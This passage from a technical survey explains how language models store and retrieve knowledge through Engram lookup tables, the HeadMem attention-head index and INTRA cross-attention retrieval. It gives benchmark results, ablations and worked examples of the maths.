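- **Match.** In the text about New York, the rescaled state is also $(1, 1, -1, 1)$. The product is 4, dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88. The model adds 88% of the value.
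- **Mismatch.** In the recipe, the rescaled state is $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$. The product is −2, dividing gives −1, and $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.27, so the model adds only 27%.

Real states have thousands of dimensions, so the gate can get much closer to 0 or 1. It can close almost completely, unlike attention, which always returns something.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded gate values in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses a slightly different gate formula. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The gates also depended on context. For one row that the model reads at "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". Cheng and colleagues had published pictures of gates opening at names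 such as "Alexander the Great", but they chose the gates that best fitted the pattern. Across 4,000 questions, Chen, Li and colleagues found the same tendency, with common word sequences generally getting smaller gates than rare names.

### Giving up experts for a table

A table adds parameters, which usually improves a model. Cheng and colleagues therefore kept the total parameters and the computation per token fixed. They varied only how many of the parameters left unused for a given token went to experts and how many went to table rows.

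The best split gave the table about 20 to 25% of the spare parameters. In models of 9.9 billion parameters, the prediction loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 with the table's share at about a fifth. Even with a share of 60%, the models did about as well as with experts alone. Beyond that the loss rose, because a table can't do the computation that experts do.

They then trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active per token. One had 72 routed experts per layer. The other had 55 and used the saved parameters for a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters.

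| Benchmark | Experts only | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

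Cheng and colleagues emphasise that reasoning scores improved more than knowledge scores. That holds for most of the English benchmarks, and the tiny gain on PopQA is odd for a module meant to act as a memory. Two Chinese knowledge exams are exceptions, with gains of 4.0 and 4.7 points.

The largest improvements came on long texts. After both models had trained briefly on texts of 32,768 tokens, the Engram model scored 97.0 on a needle test with several questions at once, compared with 84.2 for the expert-only model. On a test of following variables through a chain of assignments, it scored 89.0, compared with 77.0. A model that predicts text better might do better on these tests anyway, so the researchers also tested an earlier copy of the Engram model, whose loss equalled that of the finished expert-only model. It still scored 97.0 and 87.2. They attribute the gains to the table handling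 short phrases, which frees attention for distant text. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores and did not measure what the attention heads were doing.

Other teams have had less success with the same trade. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team also found the lowest loss with 25% in the table (1.197, against 1.202 with experts alone), but the average over nine benchmarks was slightly lower with the table (58.2) than without it (58.5). In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models from scratch. Engram raised the average score from 51.95 to 52.43 at 2.8 billion parameters but lowered it from 45.62 to 45.03 at 0.92 billion, where they suspect the smaller table caused too many collisions. Engram therefore seems to improve prediction reliably, at least above a certain size, but the large benchmark gains so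 far come from one pair of models.

Adding a table without removing any experts is safer. In the Qwen team's tests, it raised the average benchmark score from 45.4 to 47.9. Even larger tables lowered the loss further, but the benchmark scores mostly levelled off.

### Whether the table saves layers

Cheng and colleagues tested whether Engram reduces the work the early layers have to do. They converted the state after each layer into a prediction of the next token and compared it with the model's final prediction. The early layers' predictions were closer to the final one with Engram than without it.

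They also compared the two models layer by layer using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors place the same items near one another. For each Engram layer, they found the five most similar layers of the expert-only model and averaged their positions, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 with Engram corresponded to about layer 12 without it. They measured this only at the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most, so the result doesn't show a seven-layer gain for mathematics.

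In a 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2. At layer 1, attention has not yet brought in the context that the gate needs, and by later layers the model has already done much of the work that the table could have saved. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 worked slightly better still.

The Qwen results fit this account badly. The loss was 1.585 without a table and 1.541 with one at either layer 2 or layer 25. The average benchmark score was only slightly lower with the table at layer 25 (47.4) than at layer 2 (47.9). A table at layer 25 can't save the early layers any work, because they have already run. Saving them work may be part of Engram's benefit, but a table evidently helps for other reasons too, perhaps because it supplies information that the rest of the model lacks.

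### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues next removed the table's output from the trained model and left everything else unchanged. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29 to 44% of its original score, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the passage, it kept 81 to 93%. The model therefore relied heavily on the table to recall facts from training, but much less to find answers in the prompt.

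Their conclusion that the table is the model's main store of facts goes further than the test allows. As with masking a head, removing the table may give later layers input unlike any they saw in training. The table might also supply only the first step of recall, recognising the name, while feed-forward layers hold the facts about it. Removing the table would then make those facts unreachable even though the table never stored them. The expert-only model scored nearly as well on TriviaQA, so experts can support factual recall without the table if they are trained to.

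Rounding the rows gives better evidence about what they contain than zeroing them does. Chen and colleagues first confirmed that zeroing the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lowers its PopQA score from 52.4 to 15.6, with answers that are well formed but wrong. They then rounded the rows to about one bit per number, which keeps the table working but makes its contents less precise. The score fell by 3.9 points overall, by 6.2 on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 on the most popular quarter. Before rounding, the model correctly named Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*, but afterward it named Ellen Gilchrist. Rounding the rows only where the model computes its gates did no harm, so the loss came from the values. The rows evidently hold fine detail that the model needs for obscure names, though that detail might identify the book without naming its author.

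Text suits this kind of table because names and phrases recur exactly. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) found that every version with Engram produced worse images than the plain model. It also found that the learned rows contributed little beyond the effect of the extra gated pathway.

### A hundred billion parameters in ordinary memory

An expert router needs the token's current state, so the software can't determine which experts the router will choose until the model reaches that layer. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can compute them in advance and fetch the rows from the computer's ordinary memory while the processor works on the first layer.

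Cheng and colleagues measured how much a table of 100 billion parameters slows generation when attached to two small models. Generation slowed by 1.9% in a 4-billion-parameter model, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and by 2.8% in an 8-billion-parameter model. This test measured only speed, and the largest table they tested for usefulness had 18.5 billion parameters.

Two models with tables of this kind followed within the year. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, described in August, has 125 billion parameters plus 51 billion in a table at layer 2. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that outside users ran it with the 47.7 GiB table in ordinary memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters plus 196 billion in tables at two layers. The model looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens. Its developers dropped a small component of the original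 design that mixed neighbouring positions, because it helped too little.

Storing the tables in ordinary memory also leaves more processor memory for attention's KV cache. When Chen and colleagues kept DeepSeek's tables on a server's eight processors, the cache had one-ninth of the space it had with the tables in ordinary memory. Keeping tables on the processors can therefore reduce how much text the server can hold.

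### Why a user can't add a document

Engram has a table, addresses and a fast lookup, like a database, but developers fill the table by training the model. Each time the model predicts a token, training adjusts the rows it used, the matrices that read them and the layers that come after. The numbers in a row are meaningful only within that model. *TF-Engram* (2026) calls the table "part of the model optimization process".

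Suppose a company wants its assistant to know a new refund policy. With an external store, someone adds the document, and the next search can find it. Engram's rows are for sequences of two to four tokens, not documents. Someone would have to work out which numbers to store in the rows for "refund policy" so that the later layers produce the new terms, and the edit would also affect other phrases that share those rows. A question about "getting my money back" would use different rows. The assistant also couldn't cite the policy, because the rows, like a model's other weights, keep no record of their sources.

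Deleting information has similar problems. Zeroing the rows for a person's name would damage other phrases that use those rows, and the model might still recall the person through its experts.

Some designs avoid training the table. *NGM* (2026) builds its phrase vectors from the model's existing token embeddings while the model runs. This takes little compute, but those embeddings can't supply new information, such as the terms of a new refund policy.

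### Filling the table from another model

*Memory Grafting* goes further towards a table that someone can fill separately. It takes the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens, three million in all, and runs a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on each sequence by itself. The larger model's internal state at the last token becomes that sequence's row in the table, which stays frozen while a smaller model trains. At each position, the smaller model looks for the longest sequence in the table that exactly matches the text, so "princess of wales" takes priority over "of wales". If it finds none, it uses an ordinary trained Engram table.

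Building three million rows took about three hours on one A100 processor. In the 2.8-billion-parameter comparison, grafting raised the average score from 52.43 with plain Engram to 53.86 and came first on all nine benchmarks. In the smaller model, plain Engram scored lower than experts alone, but grafting scored higher (46.98, against 45.62 with experts alone).

The models had equal numbers of trained parameters, but the grafted one also had about 12 billion frozen numbers, more than four times its own size, taken from a much stronger model. The result shows that a model can use a table it did not learn. The researchers did not compare grafting with training the small model to imitate the large one, so it is unclear whether grafting is the best way to transfer knowledge from a large model to a small one.

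The source of the rows made a big difference. States from GLM-4.7-Flash raised the small model's average only to 45.83, apparently because many of them point in nearly the same direction and are hard to tell apart. States from the deeper layers of Qwen3.5 could make predictions worse. The small model also had to train its own gates and projections before it could use the table.

The researchers suggest that developers could attach a new table to a finished model, or extend an old one as new text appears, but they have not tried either. If either worked, developers could add names and phrases without retraining the whole model. Each row would still describe only a few words, as another model represented them, so the refund policy itself would have to go into the prompt or an external store.

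## HeadMem: a model's own heads as a search index

People may ask an assistant about a refund policy, or any of its other documents, long after the software first reads them. Keeping every document's full KV cache until then takes a lot of memory. A vector database takes far less but needs a separate embedding model. *HeadMem*, a paper from November 2026, proposes a store that the answering model searches with its own attention heads. The software keeps compressed keys from a few heads, uses them to find relevant text for each new question, and gives that text to the model to read. The model needs no further training, so a new document is usable as soon as the software has processed it.

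### Choosing the heads

The index has to exist before anyone asks a question, so HeadMem computes the document's keys in one run of the model and the question's queries in another run on the question alone. It uses the keys and queries from before RoPE rotates them, so the distance between tokens doesn't affect the match. Heads that work well when a model reads a document and a question together might fail under these conditions.

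To find heads that still work, the researchers used 80 questions with known answers about texts of 16,000 tokens. They scored each head with a variant of QRscore, the measure used to select QRHeads. The variant averages the attention from the question's tokens to the answer rather than to the whole relevant passage, and it uses queries and keys from the two separate runs. They averaged each head's scores over five kinds of question and kept the 16 highest-scoring of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads.

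The kinds of questions used to select the heads strongly affect performance. When the researchers drew a fresh sample of the same five kinds, 11 of the 16 selected heads stayed the same, and the test score at 128,000 tokens hardly changed (73.6, against 72.4). When they left out questions about real prose and used only artificial lookups, the new set also shared 11 heads with the original, but the score fell to 19.0. This set lacked the original's two highest-ranked heads, both in layer 2.

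### From 128 KiB to 448 bytes per token

The full KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B holds keys and values for 32 layers, with 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number. That makes

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes},$$

or 128 KiB, for every token. HeadMem doesn't need the values, because the model will read the selected text again. It also needs few of the keys. In this model, four query heads share each key head, and two pairs of the selected heads share one, so the 16 heads use 14 of the 256 key heads. At full precision, their keys take $14 \times 256 = 3{,}584$ bytes per token.

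Product quantization, a standard way to compress vectors for search, reduces this further. The software cuts each key of 128 numbers into 32 pieces of four. For each piece, it has a list of 256 typical pieces and stores only the number of the nearest one, which fits in a single byte. A key now takes 32 bytes, and the index takes

$$14 \times 32 = 448 \text{ bytes per token},$$

about 1/293 of the full cache. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 56 MiB instead of 16 GiB.

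The software can compute match scores directly from these codes:

$$q\cdot k_t \approx \sum_{m=1}^{32} q^{(m)}\cdot c^{(m)}_{z_{t,m}}$$

where $q^{(m)}$ is piece $m$ of the query, $z_{t,m}$ is the stored number for piece $m$ of the key, and $c^{(m)}_{z_{t,m}}$ is the typical piece with that number. Suppose a key has the piece $(0.9, -0.1, 0.4, 0.2)$ and the nearest typical piece is $(1, 0, 0.5, 0)$. With the query piece $(2, 1, 0, 1)$, the exact product is 1.9 and the approximate one is 2. Each piece has only 256 possible values, so the software computes all the products once per query. For each token in the document, it then looks up 32 numbers and adds them.

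The compression reduces accuracy only slightly. In nine comparisons with uncompressed keys, the only statistically significant loss was 4.8 points, in Qwen2.5-7B at 128,000 tokens. In Llama at that length, the compressed keys scored 72.1 and the uncompressed ones 72.0.

### From a question to an answer

The whole process has four steps:

1. Before any question arrives, the software splits the document into chunks of 4,096 tokens and runs each chunk separately through the model, up to the deepest layer with a selected head. It stores the compressed keys and the text. It also puts a start token before each chunk, to absorb the attention of heads with no good match, and later discards that token's key.
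2. When a question arrives, the model reads it alone. Each selected head compares its queries with all the stored keys and turns the match scores into attention weights over the whole document. The software averages these over the question's tokens and adds up the heads, which gives one relevance score per document token.
3. The software smooths the scores over eight neighbouring tokens. It takes the first and last 128 tokens of the document, then passages of 128 tokens around the highest peaks, until it has 2,048 tokens. That leaves room for 14 passages.
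4. The model reads the selected text in its original order, followed by the question, and answers.

Because the chunks don't depend on one another, a user can add text without recomputing anything, and the document can be longer than the model's context window. But a key can't reflect anything outside its own chunk. If a contract defines "the Supplier" on its first page, the keys on page 40 don't record which company that is.

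### Results at 128,000 tokens

The main benchmark, RULER-MQ, has eight separate questions about each long text. At each length it has 50 texts and 400 questions, divided equally among five kinds. Two are needle tests, two use questions about real Wikipedia paragraphs hidden among others, and one requires the model to follow a chain of variable assignments. Every search method gave 2,048 tokens to Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below are for texts of 128,000 tokens, with 95% confidence intervals for the averages.

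| Method | Average | One needle among similar ones | Several needles | One-paragraph questions | Two-paragraph questions | Variable chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 69.4 (66.3–72.5) | 97.5 | 68.8 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 60.8 |
| BM25 | 66.0 (63.3–68.9) | 93.8 | 90.6 | 76.2 | 50.0 | 19.5 |
| Dense retrieval, reranked | 66.2 (63.0–69.3) | 82.5 | 78.1 | 88.8 | 57.5 | 24.0 |
| BM25 and dense retrieval | 72.5 (69.9–75.2) | 96.2 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
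| HeadMem | 72.1 (69.0–74.9) | 98.8 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| HeadMem and BM25 | 73.9 (71.4–76.3) | 100.0 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 53.8 | 35.8 |

All methods answered the same questions, so comparing them text by text is more precise than comparing the intervals in the table. HeadMem beat BM25 by 6.1 points (interval 3.5 to 8.7). It also beat reranked dense retrieval by 5.9 points (2.4 to 9.3), but this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.16). Adding BM25 to HeadMem increased that lead to 7.7 points (4.3 to 11.1), which was significant.

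HeadMem also scored slightly above the full cache, though the interval for the difference includes zero. At 32,000 tokens, the full cache had led by 83.8 to 74.0, but its score fell by about 14 points as the texts grew, while HeadMem's fell by about 2.

For a developer choosing a search method, the most relevant baseline is BM25 combined with dense retrieval, which many systems already use. HeadMem with BM25 beat it by only 1.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.2. HeadMem can therefore replace the embedding model without losing accuracy on this benchmark, but the test doesn't show that it searches better than a good conventional system. HeadMem and dense retrieval seem to complement each other, since combining both with BM25 gave 75.2.

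HeadMem's advantage over methods that shrink the KV cache in advance is much larger. Four such methods, each keeping 2,048 entries chosen before the questions were asked, scored between 6.9 and 10.3 because they had discarded most of the answers. When the researchers used half of those entries for text that HeadMem selected for each question, StreamingLLM's score rose from 6.9 to 66.4 and SnapKV's from 10.3 to 68.7, but KVzip's rose only from 8.5 to 23.5.

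### Where dense retrieval does better

HeadMem's lead over dense retrieval comes from the needle and variable-chain tasks. On both kinds of question about real paragraphs, reranked dense retrieval had the highest score in the table. The gaps of 8 or 9 points are uncertain with only 80 questions of each kind, but dense retrieval also scored higher on other benchmarks. On six sets of document questions from LongBench, it scored 43.1 to HeadMem's 41.9 with Llama, which is not a significant difference, and 39.4 to 35.6 with Mistral-7B, which is significant. Dense retrieval was also the best search method for questions about whole books.

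On long chat histories, HeadMem with BM25 selected more of the relevant messages than dense retrieval did (87.5% versus 80.8%), but fewer of its responses contained the correct answer (43.2% versus 45.3%).

The results also depend on the model. At 128,000 tokens on RULER-MQ, HeadMem alone scored 60.9 with Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below BM25's 62.4, but the two together scored 68.2. With Mistral-7B, HeadMem scored 53.5, well below BM25's 62.6. Mistral's selected heads did especially badly on questions about real paragraphs.

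HeadMem does best against dense retrieval on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. For example, a model might need to infer that someone who lives next to a certain opera house has been to the city where it stands. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.

| Method | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
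|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 31.7 | 15.5 | 1.4 |
| BM25 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dense retrieval, reranked | 20.7 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| HeadMem | 34.8 | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| HeadMem and BM25 | 21.4 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

Some of the score at 8,000 tokens is luck, because the selection covers a quarter of the text. At 32,000 tokens it covers only 6%, so HeadMem must have found the needle far more often than a random selection would. Its lead over BM25 was significant at every length, but its lead over dense retrieval was significant only at the shortest. Adding BM25 made the results worse because matching on shared words picks the wrong passages. At 128,000 tokens, every method nearly always failed. The full cache had a further disadvantage there because the text exceeded the context window, and truncating it removed the needle in a fifth of cases.

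### Why the heads find the answer

The selected heads mostly look for words from the question. On a sequence of random tokens shown twice, they had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for Llama's other heads. Across all 1,024 heads, the induction score and the score used for selection had a rank correlation of 0.70.

The same behaviour appears in the search. Suppose the question is "What is Brandt's access code?" and the document contains "Brandt's access code is 4417". As in an induction circuit, the query at "Brandt" in the question matches the key just after "Brandt" in the document. The relevance score rises in that sentence, and the 128-token passage around the peak includes the code. HeadMem uses the match's location but not the circuit's copying step. When a question word also occurred in the document, the selected heads gave 9.0% of that word's attention to the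 tokens right after those occurrences, compared with 0.4% for other heads. Qwen2.5's selected heads instead attend to the matching word itself.

Word matching can't fully explain the results on NoLiMa. At 32,000 tokens the heads found some of the needles, although the researchers concluded that the heads miss evidence that shares no tokens with the question. Keys in later layers can hold information about more than the word at their own position, as Luger and colleagues found with the head that responded to Zambia. A few of the 16 heads may therefore match related meanings.

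Masking shows that the model also relies on these heads in normal reading. On texts of 32,000 tokens, Llama's score fell from 82.5 to 54.4 when the researchers masked the 16 heads. When they instead masked 23 random sets of 16 heads from the same layers, the median score was 79.3. Qwen2.5 fell from 71.5 to 44.1 without its own selected heads, compared with a median of 64.2 for random sets. Masking Llama's 64 highest-ranked heads lowered its score to 7.1, but masking random sets of 64 also lowered it, to a median of 48.2. A study that masked the top 64 without this control would have greatly overstated how much of the loss was specific to retrieval. Llama still scored 54.4 without its top 16 heads, so other heads can evidently find much of the evidence.

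### Missing links in a chain

Variable chains show the limits of searching by the question's words. Suppose a text states X1 = 48213, much later X2 = X1, and later still X3 = X2. If the question asks for every variable with the value 48213, it shares a number with the first statement but nothing with the others. Each chain in the benchmark has five statements, and HeadMem's selection never contained all five.

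The researchers tested whether the models could use the missing statements by adding them to the selection by hand, keeping it within 2,048 tokens. With a context of 128,000 tokens, Llama's score rose from 35.8 to 98.8 and Qwen2.5's from 23.0 to 92.2. The models can follow the chain, so the failure lies in the search. With the full cache, which contained every link, Llama scored only 60.8 and Qwen2.5 only 39.5. Supplying both necessary paragraphs for the two-paragraph questions helped less, so many of those errors have another cause. Llama's score rose from 48.8 to 63.8 and Qwen2.5's from 37.5 to 60.0, but only Qwen2.5's gain was significant.

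A second search, using what the first one found, is the obvious remedy. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, use attention to decide what to search for next, but they take the heads from an embedding model instead of the model that answers. One of their questions asks for the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont. Ordinary dense retrieval keeps returning documents about Britain's George II and Princess Amelia. Their system gives the embedding model a retrieved document together with the question, and eight heads in one layer pick out the phrase "eldest daughter of George II". The system searches a vector database for that phrase. It then reranks the results partly by a version of the question's vector from which it has removed the clue:

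$$q' = q - \frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert e\rVert^2}\,e$$

where $q$ is the question's vector and $e$ the clue's. If $q$ is $(3, 4)$ and $e$ is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$, which keeps only the part of the question that the clue doesn't cover. In this example, the reranking favours the document about George II, Prince of Waldeck and Pyrmont.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that need several documents, the system found 89.1% of the necessary documents, compared with 72.8% for a single search with the same embedding model. On MuSiQue, another such set, it found 76.5%, compared with 63.8%. On HotpotQA, where one document is often enough, the two performed almost equally. When Song and colleagues searched with the whole previous document instead of the clue, most or all of the gain disappeared, so the heads' choice of phrase matters. Removing the clue from the question's vector added less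 than one point. Song and colleagues compared their system only with single searches, not with systems in which a language model writes the follow-up queries, and they did not test the final answers.

### Earlier attempts to search with attention

HeadMem's first author had tried to build an index from a model's keys ten months earlier. In *S3-Attention*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the keys of all heads in each of four layers and used sparse autoencoders to turn the averages into features. They recorded where each feature occurred in the text, like the index at the back of a book. Each feature of a question then raised the score of the positions where it occurred, and rarer features raised it more.

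On nine LongBench tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, this index scored 22.60 alone and 24.87 with BM25. Ma and colleagues emphasise that the combination kept 99.4% of the full cache's score of 25.01. But BM25 alone scored 24.25, so the index added little, and reranked dense retrieval scored 25.04. Their prototype could also be slower than using the full cache. Even with efficient storage, it would take about 2,048 bytes per token, more than four times as much as HeadMem.

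HeadMem rebuilt this index for RULER-MQ, where the index scored 5.8 at 128,000 tokens, and then changed one part at a time to find out why. Giving each head its own softmax helped, but the search still scored well below BM25 when it used all the heads. It beat BM25 when it used only the 16 selected heads. The sparse features also worked on those heads, as long as rare features were not given more weight. Averaging over all the heads had evidently hidden a signal that only a few of them carry.

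*AttentionRetriever* (Fu, Do and colleagues, 2026) has a 3-billion-parameter Llama model read the document and the question together, rather than the question alone. The system scores each sentence by the attention it receives from the question in the best layers. It adds a second ranking from an embedding model and retrieves paragraphs that mention the most relevant people, places or other entities. Because the model's representation of the question can reflect the document, this approach can follow some chains of evidence. Earlier layers tended to find the evidence for the first part of a question, and later layers found the evidence for parts that depend on it.

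Across six collections, AttentionRetriever scored an average F1 of 0.547 for finding the right paragraphs, compared with 0.397 for GritLM, the best embedding model tested. Much of that gap comes from how many paragraphs each method returned. The embedding models always returned three, although most questions needed only one or two, while AttentionRetriever merged choices that fell in the same paragraph, so it could return fewer. When each method could make only one choice, the lead shrank from 0.150 to 0.053. On documents averaging 106,000 words, attention scores alone reached 0.391, below the 0.424 reached by the embedding model alone.

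Reading everything together is also slow. Fu and colleagues report about 127 seconds per question on these very long documents. GritLM took 102 seconds, but most of that should be indexing time, and a dense system indexes each document only once. AttentionRetriever needs another pass for each new question, unless the server keeps the document's whole KV cache.

### An index that only one model can use

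HeadMem does most of its processing once, when it indexes the text. On an H200 processor, indexing 128,000 tokens took 5.7 seconds, compared with 17.7 seconds to build the full cache. Each search then took 38 milliseconds, compared with 88 for reranked dense retrieval. But the dense index took only 0.23 seconds to build, so by these figures HeadMem would take less total time only after about 110 questions on the same text.

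A version that keeps only Llama's two best heads is much faster. These heads share one key head in layer 2, so the index takes 32 bytes per token and the software can stop each run after that layer. Indexing took 0.66 seconds and each search 9 milliseconds. Including the time to write the answers, eight questions took 1.63 seconds, compared with 1.95 for dense retrieval and 21.7 for the full cache. The two-head version scored 70.4, only slightly lower than the 16-head version. This shortcut doesn't work on Qwen2.5, where the best two heads scored 29.6.

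HeadMem is an external store. The software saves vectors outside the model before any question arrives, later compares a query with them, and puts the matching text into the prompt. An operator can add a document or trace an answer to the passages in the prompt. HeadMem replaces the separate embedding model but still needs stored vectors to search.

Because HeadMem uses the model's own heads, it is less flexible than a vector database in some ways. Its keys work only with the model that produced them, so changing the model means indexing every document again. Its index is also large. The 16-head version takes 448 bytes per token, compared with 6 for the dense index in these tests, not counting the text that both must keep. HeadMem also compares every question with every token, so searches slow down as the store grows. The two-head version took 9 milliseconds to search 128,000 tokens and 58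 milliseconds to search a million. At that rate, searching a billion tokens would take nearly a minute per question, and the 16-head index would fill 448 GB. HeadMem therefore suits long documents and chat histories better than collections of millions of passages.

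## INTRA: a model that searches its own encoded passages

With HeadMem, the model must reread the passages it finds before it can answer. Researchers at NVIDIA and the Technion in Israel introduced INTRA in May 2026. It avoids this rereading by storing each passage as vectors that the model can both search and answer from. In *Retrieval from Within*, Hoffer, Blau and colleagues (2026) argue that attention-based models already have a retrieval mechanism, so developers only need to elicit it.

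### Cross-attention

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning that one stack of layers reads the prompt and writes the answer. An encoder-decoder model has two stacks. The encoder turns a source text into one vector per token, and the decoder writes the answer. In cross-attention, the decoder compares its queries with keys made from the encoder's vectors, then combines the corresponding values, weighted by how well their keys match.

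INTRA uses T5Gemma 2, an open model from Google DeepMind. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, describe how they copied the weights of Gemma 3, a decoder-only model, into both stacks and trained the result on about 2 trillion more tokens. Each decoder head computes

$$K = [X; H]\,W_K, \qquad V = [X; H]\,W_V$$

where $X$ holds the decoder's own states and $H$ the encoder's output. A single softmax covers both, so the source text competes for attention with the words the decoder has already read or written.

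Every decoder layer attends to the same $H$. In a decoder-only model, each layer attends to the output of the layer before it, so one index can't serve them all, as *On The Adaptation of Unlimiformer for Decoder-Only Transformers* (2024) explains. In T5Gemma 2 each layer still has its own key matrix, but the software can apply that matrix to the query instead of the stored vector $k$:

$$q_\ell\,(k\,W_{K,\ell})^{\mathsf{T}} = (q_\ell\,W_{K,\ell}^{\mathsf{T}})\,k^{\mathsf{T}}$$

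With single numbers, this means that 2 × (5 × 3) equals (2 × 3) × 5. The stored vector stays the same for all layers and heads, and only the short query changes. *Unlimiformer* (Bertsch, Alon and colleagues, 2023) had already used this rearrangement to search long documents with a single index, although Hoffer and colleagues call their technique novel.

### From a question to an answer

INTRA works in five steps:

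1. Before any question arrives, the encoder reads each passage separately. The software stores one vector per token, plus a shorter version for searching in which it averages each passage down to seven vectors.
2. When a question arrives, BM25 picks a first set of passages.
3. The decoder reads the question followed by 64 learned vectors, the retrieval tokens, while attending to the first set. The software records the queries that each layer and head produces at the retrieval tokens.
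4. The software compares these queries with every passage in the store, including those BM25 missed, and selects the passages with the highest scores.
5. The decoder attends to the stored vectors of the selected passages and writes the answer.

The score in step 4 uses MaxSim, a measure from an earlier search system called ColBERT. For each query vector, it takes the best match anywhere in the passage, then adds up these matches:

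$$\operatorname{MaxSim}(q, k_i) = \sum_{a} \max_{b} \frac{q_a \cdot k_{i,b}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad s_i = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \operatorname{MaxSim}(q_\ell, k_i)$$

Here $q_a$ is the query at retrieval token $a$, $k_{i,b}$ is vector $b$ of passage $i$, and $d$ is the vectors' length. The weights $\alpha_\ell$ set how much each layer and head counts towards the passage's total score $s_i$.

Suppose the queries are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Passage A has the vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, and passage B has $(4, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$. Ignoring $\sqrt{d}$, which doesn't affect the ranking, A scores 3 + 2 = 5 and B scores 4 + 0 = 4. A wins because it matches both queries. If the software had averaged each passage into one vector, A would be $(2, 1)$ and B would be $(3.5, 0)$, and B would have won by 3.5 to 3.

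MaxSim also avoids a weakness of ordinary attention, in which the right document's contribution can shrink as the collection grows. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studied a model trained to pick out documents within its own context, and its recall fell almost to zero near a million tokens. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output dropped from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. MaxSim scores each passage separately, so adding passages creates more competitors but doesn't lower the right passage's score.

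### What the researchers trained

Retrieval training leaves the encoder and decoder frozen. It updates only the retrieval tokens (64 vectors of 2,560 numbers each, or about 164,000 numbers in all) and 272 weights for the layers and heads. The training raises the scores of passages that the benchmarks label as evidence, relative to other passages.

That small number doesn't include an earlier stage. Before freezing the decoder, the researchers fine-tuned it to answer questions from stored vectors, first on a general question-answering dataset and then on the training questions of the four benchmarks later used for testing. The first step alone took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

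### Results on 759,000 passages

The main test used a shared pool of 759,000 Wikipedia passages (about 100 million tokens). T5Gemma 2 wrote the answers for every search method. INTRA gave exactly the right answer to 42.2% of questions, averaged over the four benchmarks. The strongest conventional pipeline, a 4-billion-parameter embedding model with a reranker, reached 39.2%.

The gain came from multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages. INTRA scored 48.8% on HotpotQA, against 41.6% for the pipeline, and 52.3% on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 46.8%. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, it did slightly worse than the pipeline.

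INTRA had an advantage in this comparison because its retrieval tokens were trained on training questions from the same four benchmarks. The embedding models are general-purpose, although their training data also included HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The pool was also unusual because about 515,000 of its passages are evidence for some benchmark question, whereas most of the text in an ordinary collection is not evidence for any question people have asked.

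### Passages that only lead to the answer

Suppose someone asks where the director of the film *Salt Harbour* was born. One passage names the director, Ilse Brandt, and another gives Brandt's birthplace as Lima. The first is a bridge, since it leads to the second but doesn't contain the answer. A search based on the question easily finds the bridge, which mentions the film, but is likely to miss the second passage because the question doesn't name Brandt.

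INTRA can find the biography because the decoder attends to the first set of passages before it searches. If the first set includes the passage about the film, the queries at the retrieval tokens can reflect Brandt's name. HeadMem's queries come from the question alone, so it missed later links in a chain.

Hoffer and colleagues tested which retrieved passages matter by removing them one at a time and measuring the fall in the log probability of the right answer. They also compared INTRA with NV-ColEmbed-v2, a retriever that also uses MaxSim but is fine-tuned for search. The table shows how often each method had the passage in its top ten, across 5,288 two-passage questions from HotpotQA.

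| Passage | Fall in log probability when removed | NV-ColEmbed-v2 | INTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 6.05 | 61.9% | 73.9% |
| Bridge | 0.16 | 91.1% | 84.0% |
| Both | – | 54.3% | 64.1% |

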